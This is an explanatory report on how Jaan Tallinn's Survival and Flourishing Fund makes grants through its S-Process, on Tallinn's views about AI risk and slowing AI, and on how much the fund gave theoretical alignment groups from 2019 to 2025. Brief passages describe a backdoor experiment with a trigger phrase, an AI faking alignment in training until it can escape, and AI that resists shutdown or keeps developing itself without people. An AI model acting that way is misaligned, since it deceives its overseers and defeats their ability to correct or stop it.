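# Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as backers of theoretical alignment research

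## How Tallinn's money reaches grantees

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and investor who was a founding engineer of Skype, the internet calling service. He invested early in DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He is a major donor to work on the dangers of advanced AI, and much of his giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). People who follow the field often describe SFF as a backer of theoretical AI alignment research because its grantees include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) and Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS).

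Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Theoretical alignment researchers study this problem using mathematics and conceptual analysis. One question is whether anyone can specify a goal that an agent could pursue competently without having a reason to stop people from switching it off. Researchers can work on this with pen and paper, and an answer would apply to systems nobody has built yet. The study of what goals, beliefs and decisions are in any capable agent is called agent foundations. Theoretical alignment also includes learning theory and ideas from other sciences.

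Researchers in empirical alignment train, test or examine existing AI models. For example, they might train a language model to misbehave only when a certain phrase appears in the prompt, then give it ordinary safety training and count how often the phrase still triggers the misbehavior.

### Who decides what

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributed $2.01 million in its first grant round, held in the last quarter of 2019, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. By early 2026 the total had reached about $152 million, a figure the Longterm Wiki copied from SFF's home page. SFF's staff and advisors collect applications, organise the evaluation and pass recommendations to donors, whom SFF calls Funders. A sister company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, maintains the software.

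The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and the Casey and Family Foundation as Funders alongside Tallinn, who supplied about $8.9 million of the round's $9.6 million. Tallinn was the sole Funder in 2024 and 2025.

Tallinn publishes priorities for applicants, helps choose the evaluators, decides how much to trust each one, and makes the final decision on amounts. Other people choose which applications to admit and judge how much good each would do. Since 2024, SFF has also had an Initiative Committee, which makes grants without waiting for proposals.

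### The S-Process, step by step

SFF calls its main procedure the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process", because software simulates what would happen if a Funder delegated different sums to different evaluators.

An organisation applying to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) starts with one form, which is open all year. For 2026, SFF requires non-profit applicants to have charity status or a host charity. A lone researcher needs a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and administers the money. This is why SFF's tables list individual theorists with a host charity as the legal recipient.

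The form also serves as a request for a Speculation Grant, a quick early grant that makes the applicant eligible for the full round. Any one of about 40 "Speculators", selected by Tallinn or an SFF advisor, can approve the grant from an individual budget that is typically $400,000, according to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*. An evaluator can also admit an application directly but rarely does, and more than 95% of the applications that past panels evaluated had a Speculation Grant. The Speculators who have agreed to be named include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, so some of the people who can approve a grant may be sympathetic to theory groups.

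If a Speculator has already given a group Y dollars and the round later recommends Z, Tallinn pays a further max(0, Z − Y), so the group receives the larger of the two sums. The Speculator's budget then rises or falls depending on how the next panel values the grant. In SFF's example, Alice spends $50,000 of a $200,000 budget. The next panel values that grant at $33,000, measured against the best dollar in the round, and Tallinn has set aside enough to credit Speculators with three times the assessed value of their grants. Alice's new budget is $200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000. Speculators who want to keep their influence therefore have a reason to guess what the next panel will like, although SFF leaves them free not to.

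Next come the Recommenders, who evaluate applications in the round. They must at least skim every application that has a Speculation Grant. For each applicant a Recommender enters a marginal value function, a statement of how much good each further dollar would do. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, a Recommender in late 2021, described the entry form in *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*. It had three settings: the value of the first dollar, the point at which more money becomes useless, and the curvature in between. By default the line is straight. If the first dollar is worth v and the last useful dollar is L, then a group that already has x dollars gets a marginal value of

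v × (1 − x/L).

Once a group that could use up to $1 million has received $500,000, the next dollar it gets is worth half as much as the first. Only the ratios between a Recommender's numbers matter, so multiplying them all by ten changes nothing. The 2021 panel could also assign value to a dummy applicant called "hold", which represented saving money for later rounds.

The Recommenders then read each other's evaluations and debate them. In 2021 they held four long meetings, and the software flagged their disagreements to suggest topics. Anyone with a conflict of interest involving an applicant stayed out of the discussion of that applicant and could not fund it. Recommenders could revise their numbers until the end of the last scheduled meeting.

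Tallinn fills in his own functions for how much he values each additional dollar spent according to a given Recommender's judgment. These functions determine how much money each Recommender directs. In 2021, the Recommender with the largest share directed about twice as much as the one with the smallest.

Once both sets of numbers are in place, the software simulates the spending. Simulated Recommenders take turns giving $1,000 to whichever applicant has the highest marginal value according to their own functions, until the money runs out. Tallinn then makes final adjustments, and he can also fund groups that the process passed over. The overall budget is flexible too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives a total of $34.33 million, against an advance estimate of $10–20 million.

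The organisers can also use the same functions to simulate larger budgets. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives the results for an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million as suggestions for other donors.

### A worked example

In this invented and much simplified example, two Recommenders, A and B, each control half of a $200,000 budget. Each Recommender values every additional dollar to a given grantee equally, and both use the same scale.

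| | Theory group (first $100,000) | Evaluations group |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender A | 10 | 6 |
| Recommender B | 0 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 6 |

A rates the theory group 10 and the evaluations group 6. When A and B spend separately, A therefore gives the theory group $1,000 at a time until A's $100,000 is spent, and B gives $100,000 to the evaluations group. If the organisers averaged the two opinions first, the evaluations group would score 6 and the theory group 5, so the evaluations group would get all the money.

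The S-Process works mostly in the first way. SFF says the design generally favours what "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over what every Recommender is excited to fund, and warns that the results do not represent the group's average opinion. A project that only a minority of the panel supports can therefore receive substantial funding. In the example, the theory group gets half the budget even though B considers it worthless. A grant to a theory group is thus weak evidence of what Tallinn or most of the panel thinks of the work.

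Tallinn influences the grants through the weights he sets. If he had let A steer only a quarter of the money, the theory group would have received $50,000. A long run of grants to one kind of research would therefore be some evidence of whose judgment he chooses to rely on, even where a single grant is little evidence of his own view of the recipient.

### Tracks and the Synthetic Mean Recommender

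Since 2024, SFF has divided its main round into three Tracks, each with its own panel of Recommenders and its own budget. SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Recommenders for all three. The Main Track has six Recommenders and a planned budget of $10–20 million for 2026. The Freedom Track looks for ways to avoid concentrations of authority, and the Fairness Track looks for ways to empower the disempowered. These two Tracks have three Recommenders and $2–4 million each. In 2026, SFF added separate rounds, with their own panels, for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

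The panels' names are a poor guide to what each one funds. All three panels consider every eligible application in the main round, and SFF says Recommenders crossed the boundaries between Tracks "substantially" in 2025. Freedom Track Recommenders directed $13.99 million, several times the estimate for their Track, while the Fairness Track directed $1.8 million, less than its estimate. A theory group can get money from the Freedom Track without claiming that its research relates to freedom.

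SFF also does some averaging through the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated evaluator that combines all the Recommenders' functions and gives each person equal influence. It works like the bottom row of the table above, but its share of the money is limited. In 2025 it was $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total. MIRI's recommendation that year resembles the invented case, with $1.56 million of its $1.61 million coming from the Freedom Track and nothing from the Synthetic Mean Recommender. The zero is only suggestive, since a simulated evaluator may also give a group nothing because other Recommenders have already given it plenty.

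### Matching Pledges

Since 2025, an applicant can ask SFF to recommend part of its funding as a Matching Pledge, which Tallinn pays only as the group raises money from outside donors. The applicant chooses how much he pays for each outside dollar, from 25 cents to four dollars. Donations from Tallinn, or from entities he funds, do not count toward the match.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* gives the example of a "Beta Institute" that asks for its first $35,000 as an ordinary grant. It also hopes to raise $50,000 from others, matched at $2 for every $1 raised, so its matching pledge can be at most $100,000. If the round recommends $100,000 in total, the institute gets $35,000 outright and a matching pledge of $65,000.

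Asking for a matching pledge improves an applicant's chances. The software first runs the round without matching and records the value of each group's funding under the Recommenders' functions. It then recalculates that value with the outside dollars included, allowing for the share of the pledge that the group will probably claim. The second figure divided by the first is the group's "leverage multiplier". The software multiplies every Recommender's function for that group by this number and runs the round again. Lower matching rates give a bigger boost, because at a rate of 0.25 the group must raise four dollars elsewhere for each of Tallinn's.

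In the invented example, a multiplier of 1.25 would raise the theory group's average from 5 to 6.25, enough to beat the evaluations group even under averaging, although neither Recommender had changed their mind about the research. The drawback is that a group with few other donors may win a large pledge and fail to collect it. Pledges made up $9.71 million of the 2025 recommendations, more than a quarter, so the published totals are an upper limit on what grantees receive from the round.

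### What a Recommender found wrong with it

Mowshowitz's account of the 2021 round is the most detailed one by a Recommender. He criticises the process but praises the people in it. He listed "Ask for lots of money" among the tactics that work, and disliked the pressure this puts on organisations to grow. The tactic works because, with a straight-line function, the software stops funding a group once its marginal value has dropped to that of the next best option. If that option is half as good as the group's first dollar, the group gets half of L. An applicant that can use $200,000 then receives $100,000 if a Recommender enters that need accurately, but the full $200,000 if it persuades the Recommender to enter $400,000.

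Mowshowitz also objected that the process hardly distinguished projects a Recommender found unimpressive from those they found dangerous. B's zero in the example could mean either, and the project gets A's money either way. He proposed letting Recommenders enter negative numbers that their colleagues could see. The 2021 panel started with a partial veto, under which one objection kept a grant off the public list but did not stop the payment. The members unanimously dropped it because not using it would have looked like endorsing the grant. SFF later let Recommenders publicly disown grants, and in 2025 it marked two recommendations, to Ovelle Bio and Zig Zag Technology, as controversial in this sense.

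One argument for leaving the enthusiast in charge comes from a commenter under Mowshowitz's post, who argued that people who expect to lose should want bets with more variance, while most group decisions reduce it. Pessimists about AI see themselves as likely to lose, so this argument would favour long-shot theoretical work.

In 2021, however, Mowshowitz reported that applicants did better when their work fitted a familiar story of impact, and when insiders in effective altruism, the movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, already knew them. He blamed this partly on a lack of time, which meant that some six- and seven-figure grants received very little investigation, and he suggested hiring assistants to research every applicant beforehand. Agent foundations research, which can go years without a concrete result, seems likely to suffer from this unless a Recommender already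 knows and admires the people doing it. The identifiable replies under his post came from organisations he had criticised. One of them, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, defended its estimate of the risk of nuclear war and later lowered it.

Competition for grants has increased since Mowshowitz's 2021 account, which described money as so plentiful that an applicant mostly had to look like a better use of it than leaving it unspent. In *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024), he reported more than twice as many applications, of consistently higher quality. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) reported still more good ones, many from groups growing beyond what the panel could support. A theory group now needs a Recommender who ranks it above strong competitors, so the choice of panel matters more than it did in 2021.

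## What Tallinn says about alignment research and slowing AI

Tallinn came to AI risk through the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. He found them in 2007 or 2008, while still at Skype. About a thousand essays were scattered through a blog that Yudkowsky shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Tallinn wrote software that put them in date order, annotated the links and cut off each comment thread where Yudkowsky had stopped replying. He then emailed Yudkowsky, and they met in 2009, as he told the physicist and podcaster Steve Hsu in April 2026.

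In an April 2023 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, Tallinn recalled looking for holes in Yudkowsky's arguments and finding none. In his short version, humans rather than chimpanzees decide the future because humans are more capable, and AI will probably not stop at the human level. AI could take over that role without being conscious, as long as it was competent.

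Tallinn gave Yudkowsky's group some money, but thought it mattered more that he could repeat the arguments to people who would listen to a founder of Skype. This led him to start the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price, and the Future of Life Institute with the physicist Max Tegmark and others.

### What he wants from alignment research

Tallinn gave his most philosophical account of the alignment problem in July 2019, in Palladium's *We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power*. He separated "our homework", the questions people must answer before they build very capable AI, from questions the AI could help answer later. The homework included making sure that an AI stays on its initial course, is robust, and has the right motivation. Much of metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true, might be able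 to wait. Developers could build an AI that works out what people want, instead of giving it a finished list of values.

Tallinn's interviewer pointed out that someone would still have to judge whether that was a good idea. Tallinn said that Wei Dai, who writes about cryptography and decision theory, was one of the best people to ask how much philosophy the homework involves.

This way of dividing the problem suits theorists, since whether an agent keeps its goals while it modifies itself is a classic question in agent foundations. But in the same interview Tallinn also promoted "preference discovery", which means using AI to find out what people want and what incentives society should design for. His example of incentives gone wrong was Facebook, whose software may make users more radical because radical users click on more advertisements. He thought so few people had worked on preference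 discovery that easy gains probably remained. This research is part philosophy and part social science.

By 2023 Tallinn was more concerned about how developers train AI. Training selects a system for how it behaves, and many different motives can produce the same behaviour. In the case that scared him most, an AI realises that it is in training and acts as if it has the goal its developers want until it can escape. He compared this with evolution, which selected humans for reproducing without giving them any understanding of that aim. He credited alignment researchers with making the problem much clearer over the previous decade.

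If good behaviour can hide bad motives, behavioural tests are not enough. Tallinn's suggestions for further research were empirical, though a theorist might conclude that the field needs a better account of what goals are. When The Cognitive Revolution's host asked what researchers should do during a pause, Tallinn mentioned Neel Nanda's list of 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. He was also interested in the Alignment Research Center's project to test what models can do, and wondered whether developers could run such tests throughout training.

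Tallinn was also sympathetic to Anthropic's approach, which was to train the most capable models and do alignment experiments on them. He agreed that researchers can often learn more from the latest models, but he worried that training each new one risks a catastrophe, and he thought too few people were weighing that risk against the benefit. He preferred the approach of Conjecture, a London company in which he had invested, because it tried to combine weaker language models into more predictable systems.

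Tallinn said little about agent foundations as a research field. He did not argue in either the 2019 or the 2023 interview that donors should prefer mathematicians to experimenters. His long connection with MIRI may come more from his respect for Yudkowsky than from a view about research methods. In 2026 he said he still had not seen Yudkowsky be "completely off base".

### Why he wants to slow down

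In 2019, Tallinn told Palladium that governments should prepare to regulate large concentrations of computing power, although he was not sure they should actually do so. Satellites can spot big data centres and their energy use, whereas algorithms are very hard to monitor. His median estimate for the arrival of human-level general AI was then in the 2040s.

In April 2023 he wanted a halt immediately. The Future of Life Institute had just published an open letter that asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Tallinn put the risk of a disaster that ends all life at 1% to 50% for every tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. He took the geometric mean of the two figures:

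√(1% × 50%) ≈ 7%.

Tallinn expected the world to have room for five or six more such increases, after which, he said, humanity would more likely be dead than not. With a 7% risk at each step, however, the total risk after six steps is 1 − 0.93⁶, or about 35%, and it passes one half only at the tenth step. A risk of 11% per step, which is well within his range, would make his conclusion true after six. But he did not derive the range from anything, so the exact total matters less than whether even the lowest figure, 1%, is an acceptable risk.

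The people drafting the letter disagreed about whether to specify a length for the pause, and they added and removed the six months in different drafts. Tallinn said they settled on six months because a refusal would reveal more. If companies rejected an indefinite pause, people could say that they would have accepted a short one, but nobody could say that if they rejected six months. If they accepted, the world would know that it could pause. He also complained that AI companies kept talking about the need to slow down at some point without saying when.

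Tallinn would start enforcing a limit at the training of large models, which he compares to enriching uranium. Both use a lot of energy and happen in a few places that governments can find. Once a model exists, people can copy it, and the copies are much harder to control, as nuclear material is once it has been enriched. He expected this kind of enforcement to become less effective as chips became cheaper and more groups could train dangerous models.

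Tallinn most fears that people will hand over AI development itself to AI. He discussed AI adoption as a process of delegation in the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021). In 2023, he said that anyone who delegates a decision gives up some control over the result, and that once AI is better than people at developing AI, the most capable systems may appear without any human help.

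In his 2026 conversation with Hsu, Tallinn called the end point "self-sustaining AI", which can improve itself and maintain its own infrastructure. He suggested imagining an AI company that automates one job after another, including the chief executive's, and keeps developing AI after no people are left. At that stage, he said, people could no longer simply switch the AI off, just as they could not switch off COVID. He avoids giving a probability of doom because he fears a self-fulfilling prophecy, but he guessed it would be about 80% if he stopped working on the problem.

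Tallinn also told Hsu that his strategy at first consisted almost entirely of supporting a few niche groups and trying to interest academics. Later he and the Future of Life Institute tried to persuade legislators. They had made little progress with the current US administration, so he was turning towards building public demand for rules. He was encouraged that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model, and that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both called in January for some kind of slowdown.

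MIRI has moved in a similar direction and now campaigns for an international treaty, so donations to it may fund political work as well as theory. Asked about the treaty, Tallinn said other countries would first have to understand how much trouble they were in.

### The published priorities

Tallinn's habit of publishing priorities for applicants is older than the pause letter, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2022) already referred applicants to a statement from the round's largest Funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund still refers them to his priorities in 2026, and expects Speculators to take them into account, although Recommenders may depart from them. By 2025 the list included six ways to restrict AI. Each could take several forms, but in outline they work like this:

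- Data-centre certification: a large computing site needs a certificate to operate, and inspectors can check that it follows the rules.
- Speed limits: regulators cap the computing power that goes into training a model, or the speed at which a finished model runs.
- Liability law: AI companies pay for the harm their systems cause, which gives them a financial reason to prevent it.
- Labelling: companies have to tell people when they are dealing with an AI or looking at something an AI made.
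- Veto committees: a group of people outside the company can block a dangerous step, such as a very large training run.
- A global off-switch: an agreed authority can shut down dangerous systems around the world. One way to do this is to make each model need a new licence at short intervals, so that it stops when the authority withholds the next one.

None of these depends on a solution to the alignment problem. Certifiers and veto committees would need ways to tell whether a system is dangerous, so they could use technical research, but most of the work is law, diplomacy and engineering. The Survival and Flourishing Fund advertises a related prize of $5–20 million from Survival and Flourishing Corp for starting independently supervised inspections in which leading AI companies help check one another for security risks before deployment.

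In an online exchange with Tallinn in 2025, a critic argued that the six measures would put little pressure on AI companies. The critic said labelling would inform the public but not stop anyone from building anything. The critic had liked the liability proposal, but thought that industry lobbying had since made such laws harder to pass. Veto committees would create a false sense of security, because companies had repeatedly influenced, restructured or ignored the boards and committees that were supposed to restrain them. Certification, speed limits and the off-switch were so complicated that companies could cooperate at first and undermine them later. The critic wanted Tallinn to fund local coalitions against new data centres instead.

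Tallinn replied that the list was more than a year old and "in bad need of an update", and passed the criticism on to the people drafting one. The criticism applies more to the measures' chances of being adopted than to the measures themselves. A working off-switch would restrain companies far more than a local planning dispute would, but a government has to want one first. Tallinn's turn towards public demand in 2026 suggests he had come to see the same obstacle.

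### The argument over Anthropic

Tallinn has also invested in the companies he wants to slow down. He served on DeepMind's board and led Anthropic's first funding round. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) reported that he had put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups to "displace money that doesn't care", and that he thought he had failed. In 2025 he summed up his policy as, roughly, "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety".

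Critics object that an investment signals approval of a company and may speed up the race. Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic partly because he did not want to signal approval of the company or become biased in its favour. Another critic argued that Anthropic would have had a harder start without Tallinn and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who both invested in its first round.

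Tallinn answered that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that without him Anthropic would probably have taken venture capital from the start. That is plausible as far as the money goes. But he also believed the founders did not want investors' desire for profit to strongly influence their early strategy, and that investors who cared about safety may have helped them recruit. If so, he gave Anthropic something a venture fund could not easily have provided.

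Tallinn accepted that the criticism is fair if one judges a general policy instead of a single act. One investor's refusal changes little, but a rule that all worried investors followed might change more. Dai doubted that this reasoning applies to people, because they differ too much for us to predict others' choices from one person's. Tallinn also conceded the point about signalling, which had given him pause and which he had discussed with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares around that time. He still did not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined.

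His other defence is that he gives more when he is richer, and that the world needs his donations more if AI advances quickly. His record supports the first claim, though the evidence comes from cryptocurrency rather than his Anthropic shares. *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* committed him to donations for 2020–2024 based on the price of ether. For 2024 he owed 20,000 times the year's lowest price of $2,100, or $42 million, and his donations funded $51 million in grants. Shares in a private company are harder to turn into grants, and in 2025 he agreed that this was a big constraint. He also agreed that his policy "does not work too well" if powerful AI arrives very soon, which is when he thinks his money matters most.

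Tallinn's investments in AI companies have given him less influence than he once hoped. In 2023 he told The Cognitive Revolution that he had invested in AI research companies to have a voice in them, and had kept his stakes small to avoid speeding them up. Three years later he told Hsu that he had declined a seat on Anthropic's board because of the conflict of interest with his work at the Future of Life Institute. He said he had played no direct part in the decision to hold back Mythos and did not believe he could make any company do something it didn't want to.

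He also does not defend the investment by calling Anthropic safe. In 2023 he said that it had a much stronger safety culture than its rivals, but that this did not justify risking everyone's life. When the interviewer mentioned a leaked plan for Anthropic to raise about $5 billion, Tallinn said that the plan, if accurate, was strong evidence of a race that would "get us killed".

Tallinn has similar doubts about some of the work he pays for. Safety research at or around an AI company can make its products more useful and so help it compete. He calls this "sign uncertainty", because nobody can be sure whether the overall effect is good or bad. He says it often comes up when SFF's Recommenders debate applications. This uncertainty could be a reason to favour agent foundations, which gives companies little they can sell.

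## What the fund has given to theory groups, 2019 to 2026

SFF's grant tables show little sign that Tallinn's doubts about commercially useful research have become a preference for theory. In its eleven main rounds from 2019 to 2025, SFF recommended about $4.7 million for MIRI, ALTER and PIBBSS, or 3.3% of the roughly $142 million total. The $4.7 million excludes a MIRI grant from early 2020, made in a round that totaled only $1.82 million. More than half of the $4.7 million was recommended in the 2025 round, and Tallinn would pay most of that 2025 money only if other donors also gave.

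### What the groups study

For most of its history MIRI did mathematics and philosophy. Its researchers asked, for example, how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to prove, and how it can reason about a world it is part of.

ALTER is an Israeli non-profit that has supported Vanessa Kosoy's work in learning theory. Kosoy tries to prove guarantees about how a learning agent will behave, including when the world is more complicated than any hypothesis the agent can represent. Kosoy now leads the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), which gets its own SFF grants. ALTER also works on policy and biosecurity, so some of its grants may have paid for that work rather than theory.

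PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, runs fellowships that bring people from fields such as biology, neuroscience and economics into alignment research. Some fellows do theory and others run experiments on language models.

Several smaller grantees are closer to pure theory. Sam Eisenstat, a mathematician who used to work at MIRI, is developing a theory of when two minds with the same data would organise it into the same concepts. John Wentworth and David Lorell study a similar question. If different minds tend to settle on the same concepts, people might be able to find the concept they mean inside an AI and direct the AI towards it. James Payor works on the logic of cooperation between programs. The Topos Institute develops category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together, and alignment is only one of its intended uses.

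MIRI changed its priorities before it received its largest SFF recommendation. In January 2024 it announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research, because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time without an international halt to frontier AI development. Its agent foundations researchers left that year to work independently. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for such a halt. The 2025 recommendation was for general support, so it is better evidence of backing for MIRI's campaign than for agent foundations.

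### Recommendations by round

These are recommendations, and payments can differ. SFF warns that some grants may fall through, and some Speculation Grants were larger than the recommendations that followed.

| Round | Round total | MIRI | ALTER | PIBBSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | $2.01 million | – | – | – |
| Early 2020 | $1.82 million | on the list | – | – |
| Late 2020 | $3.63 million | $543,000 | – | – |
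| Early 2021 | $9.76 million | – | – | – |
| Late 2021 | $9.61 million | – | – | – |
| Early 2022 | $8.06 million | – | $400,000 | – |
| Late 2022 | $10 million | – | – | – |
| Early 2023 | $21 million | – | – | $460,000 |
| Late 2023 | $21.29 million | – | $339,900 | $186,000 |
| 2024 | $19.86 million | $54,000 | – | – |
| 2025 | $34.92 million | $1,607,000 | $82,000 | $1,014,000 |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H1 S-process recommendations announcement* (2019) lists MIRI among the grantees. The fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists $543,000 for MIRI, which was 15% of that round and a larger share than any of the three groups has had since. MIRI does not appear in the tables again until 2024. The fund does not list unsuccessful applicants, so this gap does not show that a panel turned MIRI down.

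MIRI does appear during the gap, but as the legal recipient of grants meant for others. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $303,000 to MIRI on behalf of AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI. Across four rounds, SFF recommended $1.29 million for AI Impacts through MIRI. Totals by receiving charity therefore greatly overstate what SFF recommended for MIRI's own work.

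The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 results at first included $49,000 for PIBBSS and $10,000 for ALTER, but the final table lists neither group. Speculators had already approved $240,000 for PIBBSS and $40,000 for ALTER, so the dashes for 2024 probably understate what the two groups received.

Topos has a steadier record than any of the three. The fund has recommended grants to it in at least nine of the eleven rounds, for a total of about $2.45 million. The first recommendation, for $150,000, appears in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019). In early 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) recommended $397,000 for Topos, almost as much as the $400,000 for ALTER.

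The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists $2,179,000 for the Alignment Research Center, more than a fifth of the round. At the time, the center combined theoretical research under Paul Christiano with a team that tested AI models. The money was for general support and the table does not divide it between the two, which makes it harder to say how much theory SFF was funding in those years. One of the Recommenders was Scott Garrabrant, then a mathematician at MIRI. The same round gave $170,000 to a project called Technical Alignment Impossibility Proofs. This is also theory, but a successful proof would be an argument against building advanced AI at all, which fits Tallinn's interest in restraint.

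The testing team applied separately in early 2023, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists $3,247,000 for it, seven times as much as for PIBBSS. The team later became METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Together with FAR AI and Redwood Research, two other groups that mostly do experiments, it accounted for about 35% of the round.

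Later that year, two separate panels advised Tallinn, SFF's own and one from Lightspeed Grants, a programme for making grants quickly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) published both panels' results together. Lightspeed recommended $339,900 for ALTER, $266,000 for Payor, $100,400 for an agent foundations project listed under the name Jha, and $493,000 for Orthogonal, which tries to write down a safe goal for an AI in mathematical form. Its recommendations for these four theory grantees came to $1.2 million, or 12.5% of its total. SFF's panel recommended nothing for any of them.

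The contrast is smaller than it looks, because SFF set its amounts after seeing Lightspeed's, to avoid giving anyone too much. But Lightspeed supplied all of ALTER's money that year, including $316,900 in the first of two instalments, and a history of the S-Process alone would omit this funding.

The tables also leave out some SFF-organised giving. SFF's total for 2024 was $41 million, according to yearly figures copied by the Longterm Wiki. The main round that year came to $19.86 million, and SFF reports another $4.1 million for a special round on hardware that could help enforce rules about how people use AI chips. About $17 million therefore went through other channels, and theory's share of that money could be higher or lower than in the tables.

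### Theory's share in 2025

How much the fund gave to theory groups in 2025 depends on who counts as a theorist. The first row below includes only the clearest cases, and each later row adds grantees to those above it. AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, had two successful applications.

| Counted as theory | Recommended in 2025 | Share of 2025 round | 2025 share without Matching Pledges | Share of 2024 round |
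|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFFINE, CORAL, Eisenstat, Wentworth, Lorell, Payor | $1.67 million | 4.9% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Add ALTER, Topos, Live Theory, Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | $2.18 million | 6.4% | 8.1% | 1.9% |
| Add PIBBSS, ACS, Timaeus | $4.18 million | 12.2% | 10.0% | 4.1% |
| Add MIRI | $5.79 million | 16.9% | 10.9% | 4.4% |

The second row lists groups with broader interests. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, for example, looks for a mathematical basis for ethics. The groups in the third row mix theory with experiments. ACS, the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, studies interactions among many AIs and people. Timaeus starts from a mathematical theory of how neural networks learn and tests it on real networks, so half its work could equally count as empirical alignment. MIRI comes last because it turned to policy.

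Theory's share in 2025 was roughly 5% to 12%. Two further grantees, Medronho ($564,000) and Missing Measures ($338,000), are hard to classify from their names. Counting both entirely as theory would add 2.6 percentage points to every row.

The increase over 2024 is large by any of these definitions. Eisenstat was the only person or group in the first row to get a recommendation in 2024, and his recommendation rose from $103,000 to $593,000. The 2024 figures would be a percentage point higher if they included the Alignment Research Center, which by then had gone back to doing only theory and received $197,000.

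Theory was a modest part of the 2025 round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,133,000 for Palisade Research, which tests whether AI models will do dangerous things such as hacking or resisting shutdown, $919,000 for FAR AI and $548,000 for METR. Together, those three got $2.6 million, compared with $1.67 million for all the groups in the table's first row. Five policy groups received even more, almost $5 million in total: the AI Policy Institute, RAND's technology and security centre, the Foundation for American Innovation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

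The individual theorists were not a token presence, however. Eisenstat's research programme got more than METR.

### Who chose the grants

The 2025 panels disagreed about MIRI, PIBBSS and ALTER far more than they did about the individual theorists. This table compares where the money came from:

| Source of the 2025 money | MIRI, PIBBSS and ALTER | First-row theorists |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $58,000 | $634,000 |
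| Freedom Track | $2,645,000 | $691,000 |
| Fairness Track | $0 | $0 |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $0 | $342,000 |

The three-person Freedom Track supplied 98% of the money for MIRI, PIBBSS and ALTER. Eisenstat and the others in his row got their money from two panels and from the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated evaluator that averages the opinions of all twelve Recommenders. They received 9.6% of the money it directed, about twice their share of the whole round. This suggests that support for these grants did not come from one enthusiast alone. It does not prove that the average Recommender preferred agent foundations, because the simulated evaluator tends to top up groups that the others have left short.

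Zvi Mowshowitz and Nell Watson were Freedom Track Recommenders in both 2024 and 2025, along with a third, anonymous Recommender each year. The Track gave MIRI $54,000 in 2024, or 1.6% of the money it directed, and $1,561,000 in 2025, or 11.2%. It had about four times as much to spend in 2025, which explains only part of the 29-fold increase. MIRI may have asked for more, its new campaign may have appealed to the panel, and its request for matching raised its score. The anonymous Recommender may also have been a different person.

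Mowshowitz wrote after the 2025 round that he saw the highest value in organisations that influence the policies of AI companies or governments, and that he still valued agent foundations and other research outside the mainstream. He could have backed MIRI for either reason. He gave low priority to developing talent, a large part of PIBBSS's work, so his colleagues may have been mainly responsible for the $1,002,000 that PIBBSS received from the Track.

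Tallinn also influenced these grants, because the Freedom Track's unexpectedly large budget depended on how far he chose to defer to its Recommenders. If he had deferred less, MIRI and PIBBSS would probably have received much smaller grants.

Four of the six Main Track Recommenders agreed to be named in 2025: Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution; Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk; Nate Soares, MIRI's president; and Malo Bourgon, its chief executive. Under the conflict rule of 2021, Soares and Bourgon could not have funded their own employer, and the Main Track contributed only $46,000 to MIRI. Eisenstat's grant is a less obvious case, because half of his total passes through MIRI as the receiving charity. The Main Track gave him $251,000, its largest contribution to anyone in the first row. A host charity usually has no say over the research it hosts, but it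 is connected to the grantee.

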